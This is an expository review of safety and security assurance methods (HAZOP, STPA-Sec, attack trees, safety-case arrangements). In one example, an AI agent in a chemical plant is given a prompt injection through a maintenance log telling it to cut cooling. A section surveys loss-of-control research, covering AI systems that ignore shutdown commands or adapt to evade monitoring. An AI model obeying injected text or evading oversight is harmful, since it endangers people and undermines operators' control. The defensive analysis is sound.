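| Hazard | Spurious safety stopping |
| Existing protection | Cross-check against lidar; checks before a test |
| Recommendations | A diagnostic for failure of the camera feed; a diagnostic for image quality |

The cart makes an emergency stop when its adaptive cruise control fails, so losing the camera image can stop it in a dangerous place. The two recommended diagnostics are a check on the camera feed and a check on image quality. The feed check would reveal an unplugged camera, but detecting tape over the lens takes the image quality check, because a covered camera still sends pictures.

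Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that an attacker does not need to target the learned components. Someone who sent false data to the planner could make the cart hit obstacles that its lidar had detected, or apply the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

Laboratory tests in the same project showed another cause of spurious stops. The software sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single brake signal then stopped the cart completely. The engineers proposed making the cart brake only after several signals in a row. This would filter out occasional errors, but an attacker who can send one false signal can probably send several, and the delay might matter in a real emergency. The lidar also missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot and mismeasured the distance to others, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the lidar cross-check.

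The team recommended doing a security-informed hazard analysis during development and reviewing it periodically, and whenever a safety-related component changes or new threat information appears. Companies that build the functions first and add security later should check at the start whether this is feasible, since late changes may affect the whole architecture. The team also thought the industry needed more people trained in this kind of analysis, because so many of the decisions depend on expert judgement.

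Applying the method to a research cart can show that it works as a procedure and produces useful recommendations, but not how vulnerable commercial vehicles are. The cart's builders followed no automotive standard and had given security only preliminary attention, and the HAZOP team expected real self-driving vehicles to have stronger protection. An entry in a HAZOP log also records only the team's judgement that an attack is credible, which is weaker evidence than demonstrating the attack.

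### The seven-step assessment

The HAZOP was one step of a longer risk assessment that accompanies PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018 on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. The full assessment has seven steps:

1. Establish the context. The team describes the system, its surroundings and its stakeholders, and agrees which decisions the assessment should support.
2. Configure the assessment. It collects existing safety analyses, identifies possible attackers and their capabilities, and sets criteria for judging risk.
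3. Analyse policy interactions. It looks for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies. For example, safety engineers may want anyone nearby to be able to stop a vehicle, while security engineers want to restrict who can command it.
4. Carry out a preliminary risk analysis. It searches the architecture for hazards, their consequences, the weaknesses that could cause them and the existing protections.
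5. Identify specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Carry out a focused risk analysis. It ranks the scenarios by the capabilities an attacker would need and the harm that could result.
7. Finalise the assessment. It reviews the layers of defence, tests how sensitive the conclusions are to its assumptions, and identifies further protections.

TIGARS applied only step 4 to the cart, so it logged lens tampering as a cause but did not rank that attack against others or work out how someone would reach the lens unnoticed. Bloomfield and colleagues expected industry to find the whole code of practice challenging.

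### STPA

HAZOP teams look for deviations from what the designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, also covers accidents in which every component works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect landing, but unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements omitted it. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

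STPA treats such accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the lander's crash around this loop. Leg vibration caused false feedback, which gave the controller a false belief, and the controller then sent a command that was unsafe in the air.

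The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. They identify unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask whether a hazard could arise because the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
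4. They write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how the process could fail to carry out a safe command properly.

Analysts turn the results into constraints that designers must enforce, such as "the engines must not shut down before landing". Writing loss scenarios is the step that depends most on imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for them, partly because beginners get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

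The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps the first three steps and adds deliberate acts to the fourth. For the lander, an analyst would ask whether somebody could forge the landing signal. Supporters prefer to start from losses because a system has only a few unacceptable losses but many possible attackers, who keep changing. A good constraint may also stop an attack that nobody predicted, because it blocks the dangerous command whatever the reason for it.

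The designers still need a threat model to know whether the constraint will hold. An altitude check would have saved the lander from its legs' false signals, but it would not stop an attacker who could also falsify the altitude reading. STPA-Sec can also miss data theft, because someone who secretly copies data may not change any command. In the data-flow-based extension of STPA-Sec, analysts therefore examine data flows too.

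### Both methods on one example

Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* uses a chemical reactor as an exercise. A toxic catalyst flows into the reactor, the reaction creates heat and pressure, and water and a condenser provide cooling. Suppose the plant's owner adds an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools. The agent reads the reactor's temperature and the maintenance log, and is allowed to change the flow of catalyst and cooling water. An operator supervises it and can switch it off.

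A security-informed HAZOP might include these rows:

| Data flow and guideword | Deviation | Accidental cause | Malicious cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature to agent: "no" | The agent relies on an old reading | A broken sensor | Someone blocks the network | Refuse changes without a fresh reading |
| Log to agent: "other than" | An entry is not a true record of maintenance | A technician describes the wrong reactor | A contractor writes that the agent must cut the cooling for a test | Do not let log entries authorise changes |
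| Agent to cooling valve: "late" | More water arrives after the reactor has overheated | A busy network | Someone delays the command | Start extra cooling automatically above a set temperature |

The contractor's entry is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A HAZOP team is likely to find it because the log is one of the data flows the team has to examine.

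An STPA team would start with the losses, which in Thomas's exercise are deaths from the toxic chemical and economic loss. It would take the release of the chemical as a hazard, and draw a control structure in which managers decide what the agent may change, the operator supervises the agent, and the agent commands the valves. Asking the four questions about the agent's commands might produce these unsafe control actions:

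| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed? | The agent does not increase cooling when the reactor is heating up |
| Given when unsafe? | The agent cuts cooling while catalyst is flowing |
| Wrong time or order? | The agent starts the catalyst before the cooling water |
| Wrong duration? | The agent stops the extra cooling before the reaction has slowed |

The team then looks for reasons the agent might cut cooling while catalyst is flowing. The thermometer might read too low. The agent might also do it when nothing has failed, if managers have told it to save water and the operator has started a new batch by hand without telling it. An STPA-Sec team would add the contractor's log entry and forged temperature readings to these possible causes. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged uranium centrifuges, also depended partly on false information about how fast they were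 spinning.

One constraint deals with all of these causes: the valve controller must not cut cooling while catalyst is flowing. It should measure the catalyst flow with its own sensor, so that it does not share the agent's false readings.

The same questions apply to the operator. Switching off the agent too late could be dangerous if the agent makes several changes before an alarm sounds, and an attacker could cause the delay by sending false alarms until the operator stops taking them seriously. Switching it off at the wrong moment, such as while it is increasing the cooling, could also be dangerous. A HAZOP limited to the agent's data flows would probably miss these problems. An STPA team could miss the contractor's attack if it left the maintenance log out of the control structure.

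### FMVEA and attack trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each component could fail, what effects would follow, how severe and frequent those would be, and how easily someone would detect the failure. Many of the failures they find endanger nobody, and a presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, uses this fact to distinguish an unreliable system from an unsafe one.

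Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) covers both the ways each component could fail and the ways an attacker could make it misbehave. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) groups it with HAZOP as a method that uses guidewords. In the plant, the engineers would record that the maintenance log might lose an entry (a failure) or accept a false one (a threat). They would then look for the vulnerability that makes the threat possible, such as a password shared by all contractors. STPA analysts could easily miss such a detail because they work from functions and commands. FMVEA is weaker at finding harm that comes from several components interacting, as when the operator starts a batch without telling the agent.

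Looking only for failures in a learned component misses an important class of problem, because accurate output can also be hazardous. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) make this point in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. A lane-keeping system might correctly locate old markings that road workers had tried to remove, and steer the car into the next lane. The paper therefore classifies a model's hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether developers would have expected them. It treats adversarial changes to the input as one source of error. But an attacker could also exploit accurate output, for example by painting a realistic lane marking in the wrong place.

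An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. Analysts break the goal into the steps that would achieve it, and mark whether the attacker needs all of the steps or only one. For the plant, a small tree might look like this:

- Goal: make the agent cut cooling while catalyst is flowing. Any one of these is enough:
  - Plant a false log entry. This takes both write access to the log and wording that the agent will act on.
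  - Forge the temperature. This takes both access to the sensor network and readings that look plausible.
  - Take over an account that can give the agent orders.

The tree shows that protecting the log would leave two other routes open. HAZOP and FMVEA teams usually consider one deviation or component at a time, so they can miss an attack that combines several steps. But an attack tree helps only with goals that somebody has already thought of, so teams often take the goal from a hazard analysis.

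Fault trees have the same structure as attack trees, with accidental events in place of an attacker's steps, and analysts can combine the two. Suppose that a valve controller blocks dangerous commands but is broken for one day a year. An ordinary fault tree might treat a dangerous command on that day as a rare coincidence, but an attacker who can tell when the controller is broken can wait until then to send one.

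### Loss of control over AI systems

Since 2025, several researchers have used STPA to study how people could lose control of an AI system. The danger may then come from the AI itself, with no outside attacker. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of causes that analysts can use as prompts in the later steps of STPA. The table covers a simple loop in which people control a process that contains an AI. One cause is an off switch that fails because the AI has its own goals and obeys only commands that do not interfere with those goals. Others include AI processing information faster than its supervisors can, and organisations becoming too dependent on a system to restrict it.

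The paper demonstrates the table on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. It does not cover malicious people, so the table is of limited help against a human attacker. It also leaves out groups of AI agents working together.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) studies a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. It uses public documents to identify six losses and eight hazards. One of the hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it acts.

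In the paper's STPA, a safety and security team oversees software engineers and the agent, all of which affect the company's code. One unsafe control action is the team ordering the agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the company's decision procedure is slow or a warning is waiting in a queue. The paper mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that made one change a minute would make 30 changes in that time, even if the order to stop worked perfectly.

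Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a planned control structure is complete. Applying it to companies' published safety frameworks and to enacted laws revealed about 50 possible gaps. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but no one who could reduce it. Such a person may exist inside a company, so this is evidence of a gap in what the public can check.

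The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. It suggested four ways in which good controls could deteriorate:

- Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and reviewers get busier, so several controls weaken together.
- A company introduces a new model while its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
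- The agent writes so much of the code and so many of the tests that its own habits become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation with the code, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. Confirming it would require data from inside a company. They also warn that other analysts might draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

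Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP partly because it assumes well-defined processes with a clear intent rather than adversarial dynamics. That is a reasonable objection to using HAZOP on a whole company, but the golf cart team included an adversary in its HAZOP without much difficulty. FRAM is no better at handling adversaries. As they acknowledge, it assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid monitoring.

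Attackers can also target the hazard analysis itself. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to propose loss scenarios, and caution that this may have skewed which ones they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools of this kind, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include a report issued with unresolved errors and an analysis steered by a tampered system description. For example, an attacker might keep prompt injection out of the results by deleting the maintenance log from the description of the chemical plant.

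### Do these methods find enough?

Leveson and Thomas make the boldest claim for any of these methods. They write that in every comparison with traditional methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, with less time and effort. In some comparisons, they report, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the accident provides an independent standard. But their handbook gives no figures and refers readers to workshop presentations for some of the evaluations. Leveson also developed STPA, so she has an interest in its success.

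An experiment by other researchers gives more modest support. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each to identify software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

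| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about effort. Per hour of work, it produced only about 10% more requirements than FMEA. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and each session was limited to two hours, which may have held back the STPA groups in particular.

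The shares of requirements are also hard to interpret. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call them recall, which normally means the proportion of known items that a method finds. But the three averages add up to 100%, which would happen only if no two methods found the same requirement, or if the total counted duplicates separately. The second seems more likely, in which case the figures compare how much each method produced and are a poor measure of how much it missed. The comparison also uses only nine group reports, three for each method.

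The experiment did not test whether any method finds attacks, and it left out HAZOP. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues listed understanding the differences between STPA-Sec and security-informed HAZOP as a next step for their project. Researchers have since adapted both HAZOP and STPA to systems with learned components, but *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls STPA only "arguably more effective" for complex systems of this kind. For AI, Barrett and colleagues cite 2025 work by Simon Mylius which found that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss, but unstructured methods are easier to improve on than a well-run HAZOP.

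Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis method that guarantees finding every hazard. A company could at least estimate how many it has missed by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The estimate assumes that the teams miss hazards independently. If both teams have the same training and use the same method, they will tend to overlook the same attacks, and the true number will be higher.

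## Where should security sit in relation to the safety case?

Once a team has found an attack that could hurt someone, it has to argue that the system is still acceptably safe. Engineers disagree about whether that argument belongs in the safety case, in a security case, or partly in each. The choice affects who checks the argument. It also matters because two teams can each assume that the other has dealt with an attack.

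One claim in a self-driving car's safety case is that the model in the vehicle is the one the engineers verified. This could become false by accident, for example if a download breaks off halfway or a technician installs the version for a different camera. Someone could also make it false deliberately by replacing the model, restoring an old version with a known flaw, or stealing the key the manufacturer uses to sign updates. Engineers have proposed at least five ways to arrange the argument for this claim, which makes it a useful example for comparing them.

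### Equal branches under one claim

A team can give safety and security equal standing under a single top claim. *Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates* (Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues, 2018) does this for software updates that a carmaker sends wirelessly. These updates save the owner a trip to the dealer, but they also give attackers a new way in and remove the technician who would have checked the installation. Updates can be dangerous even without an attacker. One update to an entertainment system made the car's head-up display restart repeatedly, with distracting purple flashes.

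The researchers wrote a template, which developers fill in like the argument patterns in AMLAS. Developers can use it before the product exists to find out what evidence they will need. The top claim is that a system does what it should, does not make the vehicle less safe and creates no security vulnerabilities during its expected lifetime. Six claims support it, on requirements, implementation, maintenance, operation, configuration management and change management. Each covers both safety and security. The maintenance claim, which matters most for updates, divides into a safety branch and a security branch.

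Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to treat safety and security together because teams that analyse them separately may write conflicting requirements, and the conflict can create a hazard. Separate teams may also miss dangers that arise only when safety and security problems combine.

In this arrangement, the claim about the car's model would need support from both branches. The safety branch would show that the installation finished and that the version suits the car, and the security branch would show that nobody altered the model on the way. A reviewer can easily see whether the security work is missing, but will find it harder to see that both branches rely on the same installation program and that one flaw in it could defeat both.

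The researchers tried the template on Uptane, an open-source design for protecting software updates to cars. They listed possible threats with STRIDE, Microsoft's classification of attacks into six types, such as faking an identity or tampering with data. They then compared a sample Uptane program with the protections the template required and found a weakness in how the car learns the time.

A car contains many small computers. The main one collects a random number from each of the others and sends these numbers to a time server. Each computer accepts the server's answer only if its own number was part of the exchange. In the sample program, the main computer sent the numbers without a signature, so someone able to intercept its messages could attack as follows:

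1. The attacker deletes all the numbers from a request, and the main computer ignores the answer.
2. The main computer sends its next request without any numbers. The attacker adds some of the deleted ones.
3. The main computer accepts the answer and passes it on, but only the computers whose numbers the attacker restored accept the new time.

If a carmaker programmed each computer to check for a recent time before installing an update, some computers might install it while others did not. The car could then run a new perception model with old camera software, a combination nobody had tested. Signing the request would prevent this attack.

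So the template led its users to a real weakness in working code. This is modest evidence, because the program was only a sample and the harm depends on how a carmaker uses the time. A security team with the same list of threats might also have found the weakness without an assurance case. Uptane has since become more important. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) report that developers were building it into Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system whose users include Toyota, Ford and Mercedes.

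### Safety first, then a search for sabotage

The McMaster group later began to doubt that safety and security should be given equal standing. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023), by Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, explains that an attacker can cause an accident by bypassing a barrier that the designers built against a hazard. A team could therefore write the safety case first and then look for where an attack would invalidate it. If this works, the team may be able to protect safety without a general security analysis.

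The group tried the idea on a fast-food coffee cup. A cup contains no software, which makes it clear that malice includes more than hacking. The work goes as follows:

1. The team writes a safety case that considers only accidents. The cup is safe if its requirements are right, its design meets them, the factory follows the design, and nothing damages the cup in storage. The team assumes that the cup contains nothing toxic, so it only has to prevent burns.
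2. It marks the claims and assumptions that a malicious person could make false. Somebody could poison the cups, so the assumption about toxic material no longer holds. All four of the claims that support safe storage are vulnerable too.
3. It adds the missing protections, such as restricting access to the storeroom, vetting the people who use it and protecting packages from tampering.
4. It rewrites the argument so that the claims cover accidents and malice together.

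Without the rewriting, each claim would have small, separate safety and security arguments under it, with much the same content in both. Bandur and colleagues had decided from experience to avoid this. In their example, the safety claims are about cups and the new security claims are about packages of cups. The team rewrites both as claims about packages, which must be kept in a restricted, monitored place where neither accident nor malice can expose the cups to moisture, pressure or toxic substances. At least two people check the packages every week and enter their names in a record that nobody can alter.

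Bandur and colleagues don't think protection against accidents is enough. A well-designed lid may prevent a spill when someone knocks the cup over, but a malicious person could damage the lid without the customer noticing.

For the car, the original safety case might use a checksum to show that the model arrived intact. A team looking for possible attacks would change the claim to require a signature, since a checksum does not stop an attacker. Readers can then see which safety claim the signature supports. But the team examines only what the safety case mentions. If the safety case omits the tool that converts the model for the car's small computer, the team won't consider whether an attacker could tamper with that tool.

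Bandur and colleagues acknowledge that their technique is not a full security analysis and does not apply to parts of the argument that only describe a safety process, such as a hazard analysis that ignored attackers. This is a serious gap, because such an analysis may have left out a hazard as too unlikely when an attacker could cause it at will. The evidence for the method is one worked example about a cup, whereas applying the 2018 template had at least uncovered a flaw in software. The group left a comparison with the equal treatment of safety and security to future work.

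### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

A team that considers security only after completing the safety case may find that it needs a different design. In security-informed safety, which Bloomfield and colleagues applied to the golf cart, engineers consider attacks from the start and include in the safety case any that could defeat a safety claim.

A safety case is about how a system will behave in its real surroundings, which may include attackers, so a case that ignores them is incomplete. Bloomfield and colleagues sum this up in the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They argue that the isolation of systems is often a myth, although engineers used to dismiss security concerns because their systems ran on specialised hardware and software or had no connection to the outside world. As an example of what attackers can do to industrial systems, they cite the December 2015 attack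 on the Ukrainian power grid, in which intruders disconnected 30 substations and cut off 80,000 customers.

They also argue that customers don't want to pay twice for assurance, or to learn late in a project that safety and security requirements conflict and engineers have to redesign the system.

When Bloomfield and colleagues analysed what security would change in a safety case, they concluded that a significant portion would need revision. For the claim about the car's model, some of the areas they identify would raise questions like these:

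| Area | Question about the car's model |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | Who could have changed the model before the manufacturer signed it? |
| Attackers' growing abilities | For how many years will the signature method remain hard to break? |
| Independence of safety barriers | Could one intruder alter both the model and the guard that watches it? |
| Use of the device to attack others | Could a hijacked car send false updates to other cars? |

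To answer these questions, the team has to state what sort of attacker it expects and how long its protection should last. The safety case for a car with a 15-year life might have to include a plan for replacing the signature method. The team would not have to consider someone who copies the model to sell it, because the car would still be running the model that the engineers verified. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* similarly covers attacks that create hazards, but not security in general, which often deals with lost data or money.

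Security-informed safety cases can also help engineers judge reports of attacks. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show how someone might hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. Whether this would work on a real aircraft depends on how closely the simulator matches certified flight systems. Bloomfield and colleagues think a proper security-informed safety case would show that the match was poor and help rebut the claim.

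Security-informed safety also has official support in Britain, where the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes a code of practice for railways. The code is mainly about cybersecurity but also covers physical security and staff screening. Official support suggests that people in the industry find the approach practical, but it is not evidence that the approach prevents accidents.

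### Separate cases with planned exchanges

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) argues that combining safety and security in one process may be impractical for real organisations. Companies often have a large, well-established safety team and a small security team in a different place. The security engineers cannot attend every meeting, but methods like HAZOP need all the experts in the room. A safety engineer who judges security without them may be overconfident. Redoing a joint analysis can also take longer than the time between major security patches. Johnson and Kelly report that none of the unified methods had become widely used.

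On the other hand, teams that work entirely apart find conflicts late, when changes are expensive. Johnson and Kelly therefore propose the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), in which each team keeps its own methods and writes its own argument, but the two exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. Johnson later set out the technical part in five steps:

1. The teams agree on goals, shared terms and synchronisation points.
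2. Each team describes its assurance process.
3. Each team describes its argument.
4. The teams link related items, such as a vulnerability and the hazard it could cause.
5. They update the links when something changes.

In the car's safety case, the claim about the model would cite the security case as part of its support. The security team would keep the evidence about signing keys, and a link would connect "someone steals a signing key" to "the car drives with an untested model". If a key leaked, the safety team could follow the link to see which hazards it had to reconsider. Such links make the dependence between the teams explicit, but only where somebody has drawn them. The safety engineers may also see little of the evidence behind the security team's assurances.

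Gallina, Montecchi and colleagues give an example of such a link in *Multi-concern Dependability-centered Assurance via Qualitative and Quantitative Co-analysis*. In their hypothetical automated car, a technician can update the main computer's software from a USB stick. An attacker who tampers with the update could corrupt the camera data. The computer might then command too much torque, and the car could go out of control. Carmakers have a practical reason to make such links, because ISO 26262 requires a safety case and ISO 21434 requires a separate cybersecurity case.

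Separate safety and security evaluations can easily leave a risk unexamined. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that passes both reviews. The security testers look for familiar software flaws, and the safety board checks that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a specially designed pattern. The scenario is hypothetical but plausible. SSAF would help only if the teams had planned to discuss manipulated sensor inputs.

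The evidence for SSAF comes from case studies. Johnson applied parts of it to an insulin pump, the assessment principles of the British nuclear regulator, and the EULYNX railway signalling project. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) uses it to connect IEC 61508 with Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating product security, through a Bayesian network, which calculates how changes in one probability affect others. Johnson calls the evaluation partial and concludes that SSAF has "some utility" in relating safety to security and in finding organisational gaps. The case studies support using SSAF to organise the work, but do not show that the resulting systems are safer.

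In 2025 the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network based in Britain, published guidance on writing a combined case with SSAF. The guidance extends the principles in a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) provides a framework for exchanges between organisations, in which hospitals and manufacturers can use assurance cases to tell each other about risks.

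### Security as one objective among many

The Club's guidance on autonomous systems, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), treats security more narrowly. It lists objectives that developers should show they have met. Objective ARC1-4 is that "adversarial attempts to disrupt the computation are tolerated." The computation here means the learned algorithm and the software and hardware that run it. Neighbouring objectives cover broken sensors, inputs unlike the training data, internal faults and incorrect outputs. Developers can give an objective only superficial attention if they justify this for their system.

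ARC1-4 covers pictures that fool a classifier, poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained networks, and malicious code in software libraries. SCSC also mentions inputs that an attacker designs to slow the computation or waste energy, which could matter in a car even if the eventual answer is right. It leaves protecting design information and screening staff to ordinary security engineering.

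This division avoids repeating existing security standards and lets developers concentrate on what machine learning changes. SCSC advises developers to get data from sources they trust and to keep strict control over versions of data and networks. It suggests that developers who cannot establish that a library is trustworthy might use it to experiment, then rewrite their chosen approach under a stricter development process.

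The claim about the car's model would fit only partly under ARC1-4. A pre-trained network with a hidden flaw clearly belongs there, but SCSC deals with updates in a different group of objectives, and an employee who steals the signing key is a matter for staff screening. ARC1-4 draws attention to attacks that a conventional security team may not know about, but a developer who relied on it alone could miss an attack that combines several steps, such as bribing an employee for the key and using it to install a poisoned model.

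The wording quoted here comes from the third version of the guidance, which is still the one on the web page of SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has the same stated aim and scope.

Several projects had used the objectives by 2022, which led SCSC to clarify one objective and drop another, neither of them about attacks. SCSC says the objectives are still based more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use". The projects are therefore weak evidence for ARC1-4 in particular.

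### When a safe stop helps the attacker

Safety and security requirements can also conflict. Engineers often design a machine to stop when something goes wrong, since a stationary train or car is usually safer than one that is out of control. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this makes denial-of-service attacks, which put a system out of action, relatively easy.

Suppose a self-driving car checks its model's signature every few seconds and stops if the check fails. This protects people from a corrupted or replaced model. But an attacker who only wants to stop the car can make the check fail by changing a single byte of the model.

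The stop looks safe when only accidents are considered, but it may be dangerous if an attacker can trigger it. If memory faults caused one needless stop in every 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would have ten such stops a day. If one stop in 1,000 happened somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing, there would be one dangerous stop every 100 days. An attacker who could corrupt the model in every car might stop all those on the road at once, or stop a particular car while it was on a crossing, so the one-in-1,000 figure would no longer apply.

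The team cannot simply add attacks to this calculation. As Gallina and colleagues explain, engineers can estimate how often people will be exposed to a hazardous event but not how often someone will attack. Under ISO 21434, they instead rate qualitatively how feasible an attack is, so the team has to compare a rate of faults with a judgement about attackers.

Stopping one system can also create danger in another. Dstl's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from the UK's defence science laboratory, gives the example of a railway attack that shuts down a service, which may deprive signallers and drivers of information they need for safety. The workarounds can increase their mental workload and make mistakes more likely.

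Each of the five arrangements gives a team some chance of noticing the problem with the car, and some way of missing it:

| Arrangement | How the team might notice | How it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Equal branches | Someone compares the two branches | One branch shows that the car stops, the other that it rejects altered models, and both look complete |
| Safety first | Someone asks how an attacker could exploit the stop | The team looks for claims that malice makes false, and "the car stops if the check fails" remains true |
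| Security-informed safety | The hazard analysis lists an attacker as a cause of needless stops | The team assumes that a stopped car is harmless |
| Separate cases with exchanges | The teams have planned to discuss the stop | The discussion comes after the engineers have fixed the design |
| Objective ARC1-4 | The team counts a forced stop as a disruption | It takes the stop as proof that the car tolerated the attack |

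Security-informed safety has an advantage here because a hazard analysis can reveal that stopping is dangerous before anyone writes a claim about it. The search in the coffee-cup example is weaker because the attacker does not have to break the safety mechanism, which works as its designers intended.

A conflict between safety and security can remain after engineers have noticed it. SCSC suggests that a system which detects malicious code could reload the original software from a protected store. This works only if the system can cope during the reload and false alarms are rare. Reloading might keep the car moving, but the stored model could be an old one, and Chowdhury and colleagues recommend version control partly to stop attackers from reinstalling older software. The security engineers may therefore want the car to refuse every old version, while the safety engineers want it to have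 one to fall back on.

One compromise would be to keep the previous model but let the car use it only to drive slowly to a safe place. The manufacturer would have to delete the old model if someone found a serious flaw in it. The compromise fits Bloomfield and colleagues' conclusion that critical systems need to be able to recover from attacks as well as prevent them. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept from the old model to reduce the risk from a sudden stop. In 2025, SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* was still developing guidance on evaluating such risks, and trade-offs were among the topics it was considering.

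A trial by Dstl suggests how hard the coordination can be. Dstl had found no earlier examples of tools or practice for combining safety and human factors with its approach to secure design. It commissioned a supplier to adapt an open-source tool and use it to write requirements for software connected with a supply drone. In about a week, the supplier produced 23 requirements on human factors and safety, 8 on security and 26 general user requirements. Dstl had prepared a list of points in advance, and the requirements covered 69% of those about equipment, half of those about training and none of those about military doctrine.

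Dstl thinks more time and better access to defence experts would have improved the coverage. But some requirements apparently went unnoticed because several people were working in the tool at once. One requirement, that the drone should detect false GPS signals, was outside the scope of the software. Dstl recommends passing such requirements to whoever is responsible for the wider system. This was one short trial with no comparison group, but it suggests that putting safety and security in the same tool does not ensure that people notice each other's work.

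### Duplication, gaps and secrecy

Separating what a safety case should contain from who should write it removes some of the disagreement. Security-informed safety is mainly the view that attacks that could defeat a safety claim belong in the safety case. SSAF is mainly a way for two teams to work together. The Club's working group on security-informed safety evidently sees no contradiction between them, since it used SSAF for its own guidance. A carmaker could also use ARC1-4 as a checklist for the learned component, provided someone deals with what ARC1-4 leaves out.

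Keeping safety and security in separate branches or cases duplicates work. If the same access rule supports both a safety claim and a security claim, somebody has to update both when the rule changes. Merging the claims avoids this but makes them harder to review. A safety engineer can judge whether damp would weaken a cup, and a security expert can judge whether a lock would keep out an intruder, but reviewing a merged claim about storage takes both kinds of expertise. Since a missed interaction can injure someone and duplication mostly wastes time, it makes sense to merge claims where safety and security affect each other and accept some repetition elsewhere.

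Some security failures harm nobody physically. Even with equal branches for safety and security, Chowdhury and colleagues considered only the protection of downloads and left out financial loss, identity theft and data loss. A company that wants to protect its customers' data needs a wider security case, whichever arrangement it chooses for safety. A security failure that harms nobody at first can also create a safety risk later. A thief who copies a car's AI model does not change how the car drives, but can use the copy to search in private for inputs that fool the car. The security team should therefore tell the safety team about the theft even if nobody is in immediate danger.

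Secrecy is a harder problem. Regulators and certifiers need a transparent safety argument, but Johnson and Kelly warn that such an argument can show attackers the system's weaknesses. SSAF includes steps for restricting what the teams share. For example, the car's safety case could state that the car checks a signature without revealing where the manufacturer keeps its keys. The safety reviewers would then have to trust evidence they could not see. A reviewer with access to both cases could check it for them, but would need to understand both disciplines. The shortage of people with the right skills was one of Johnson and Kelly's reasons for keeping the teams separate.

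## What evidence can show that a model withstands attack?

A team can learn a lot about accidental failures by running the system many times and counting its mistakes. This method works badly for attacks, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

### What a run of successful tests can show

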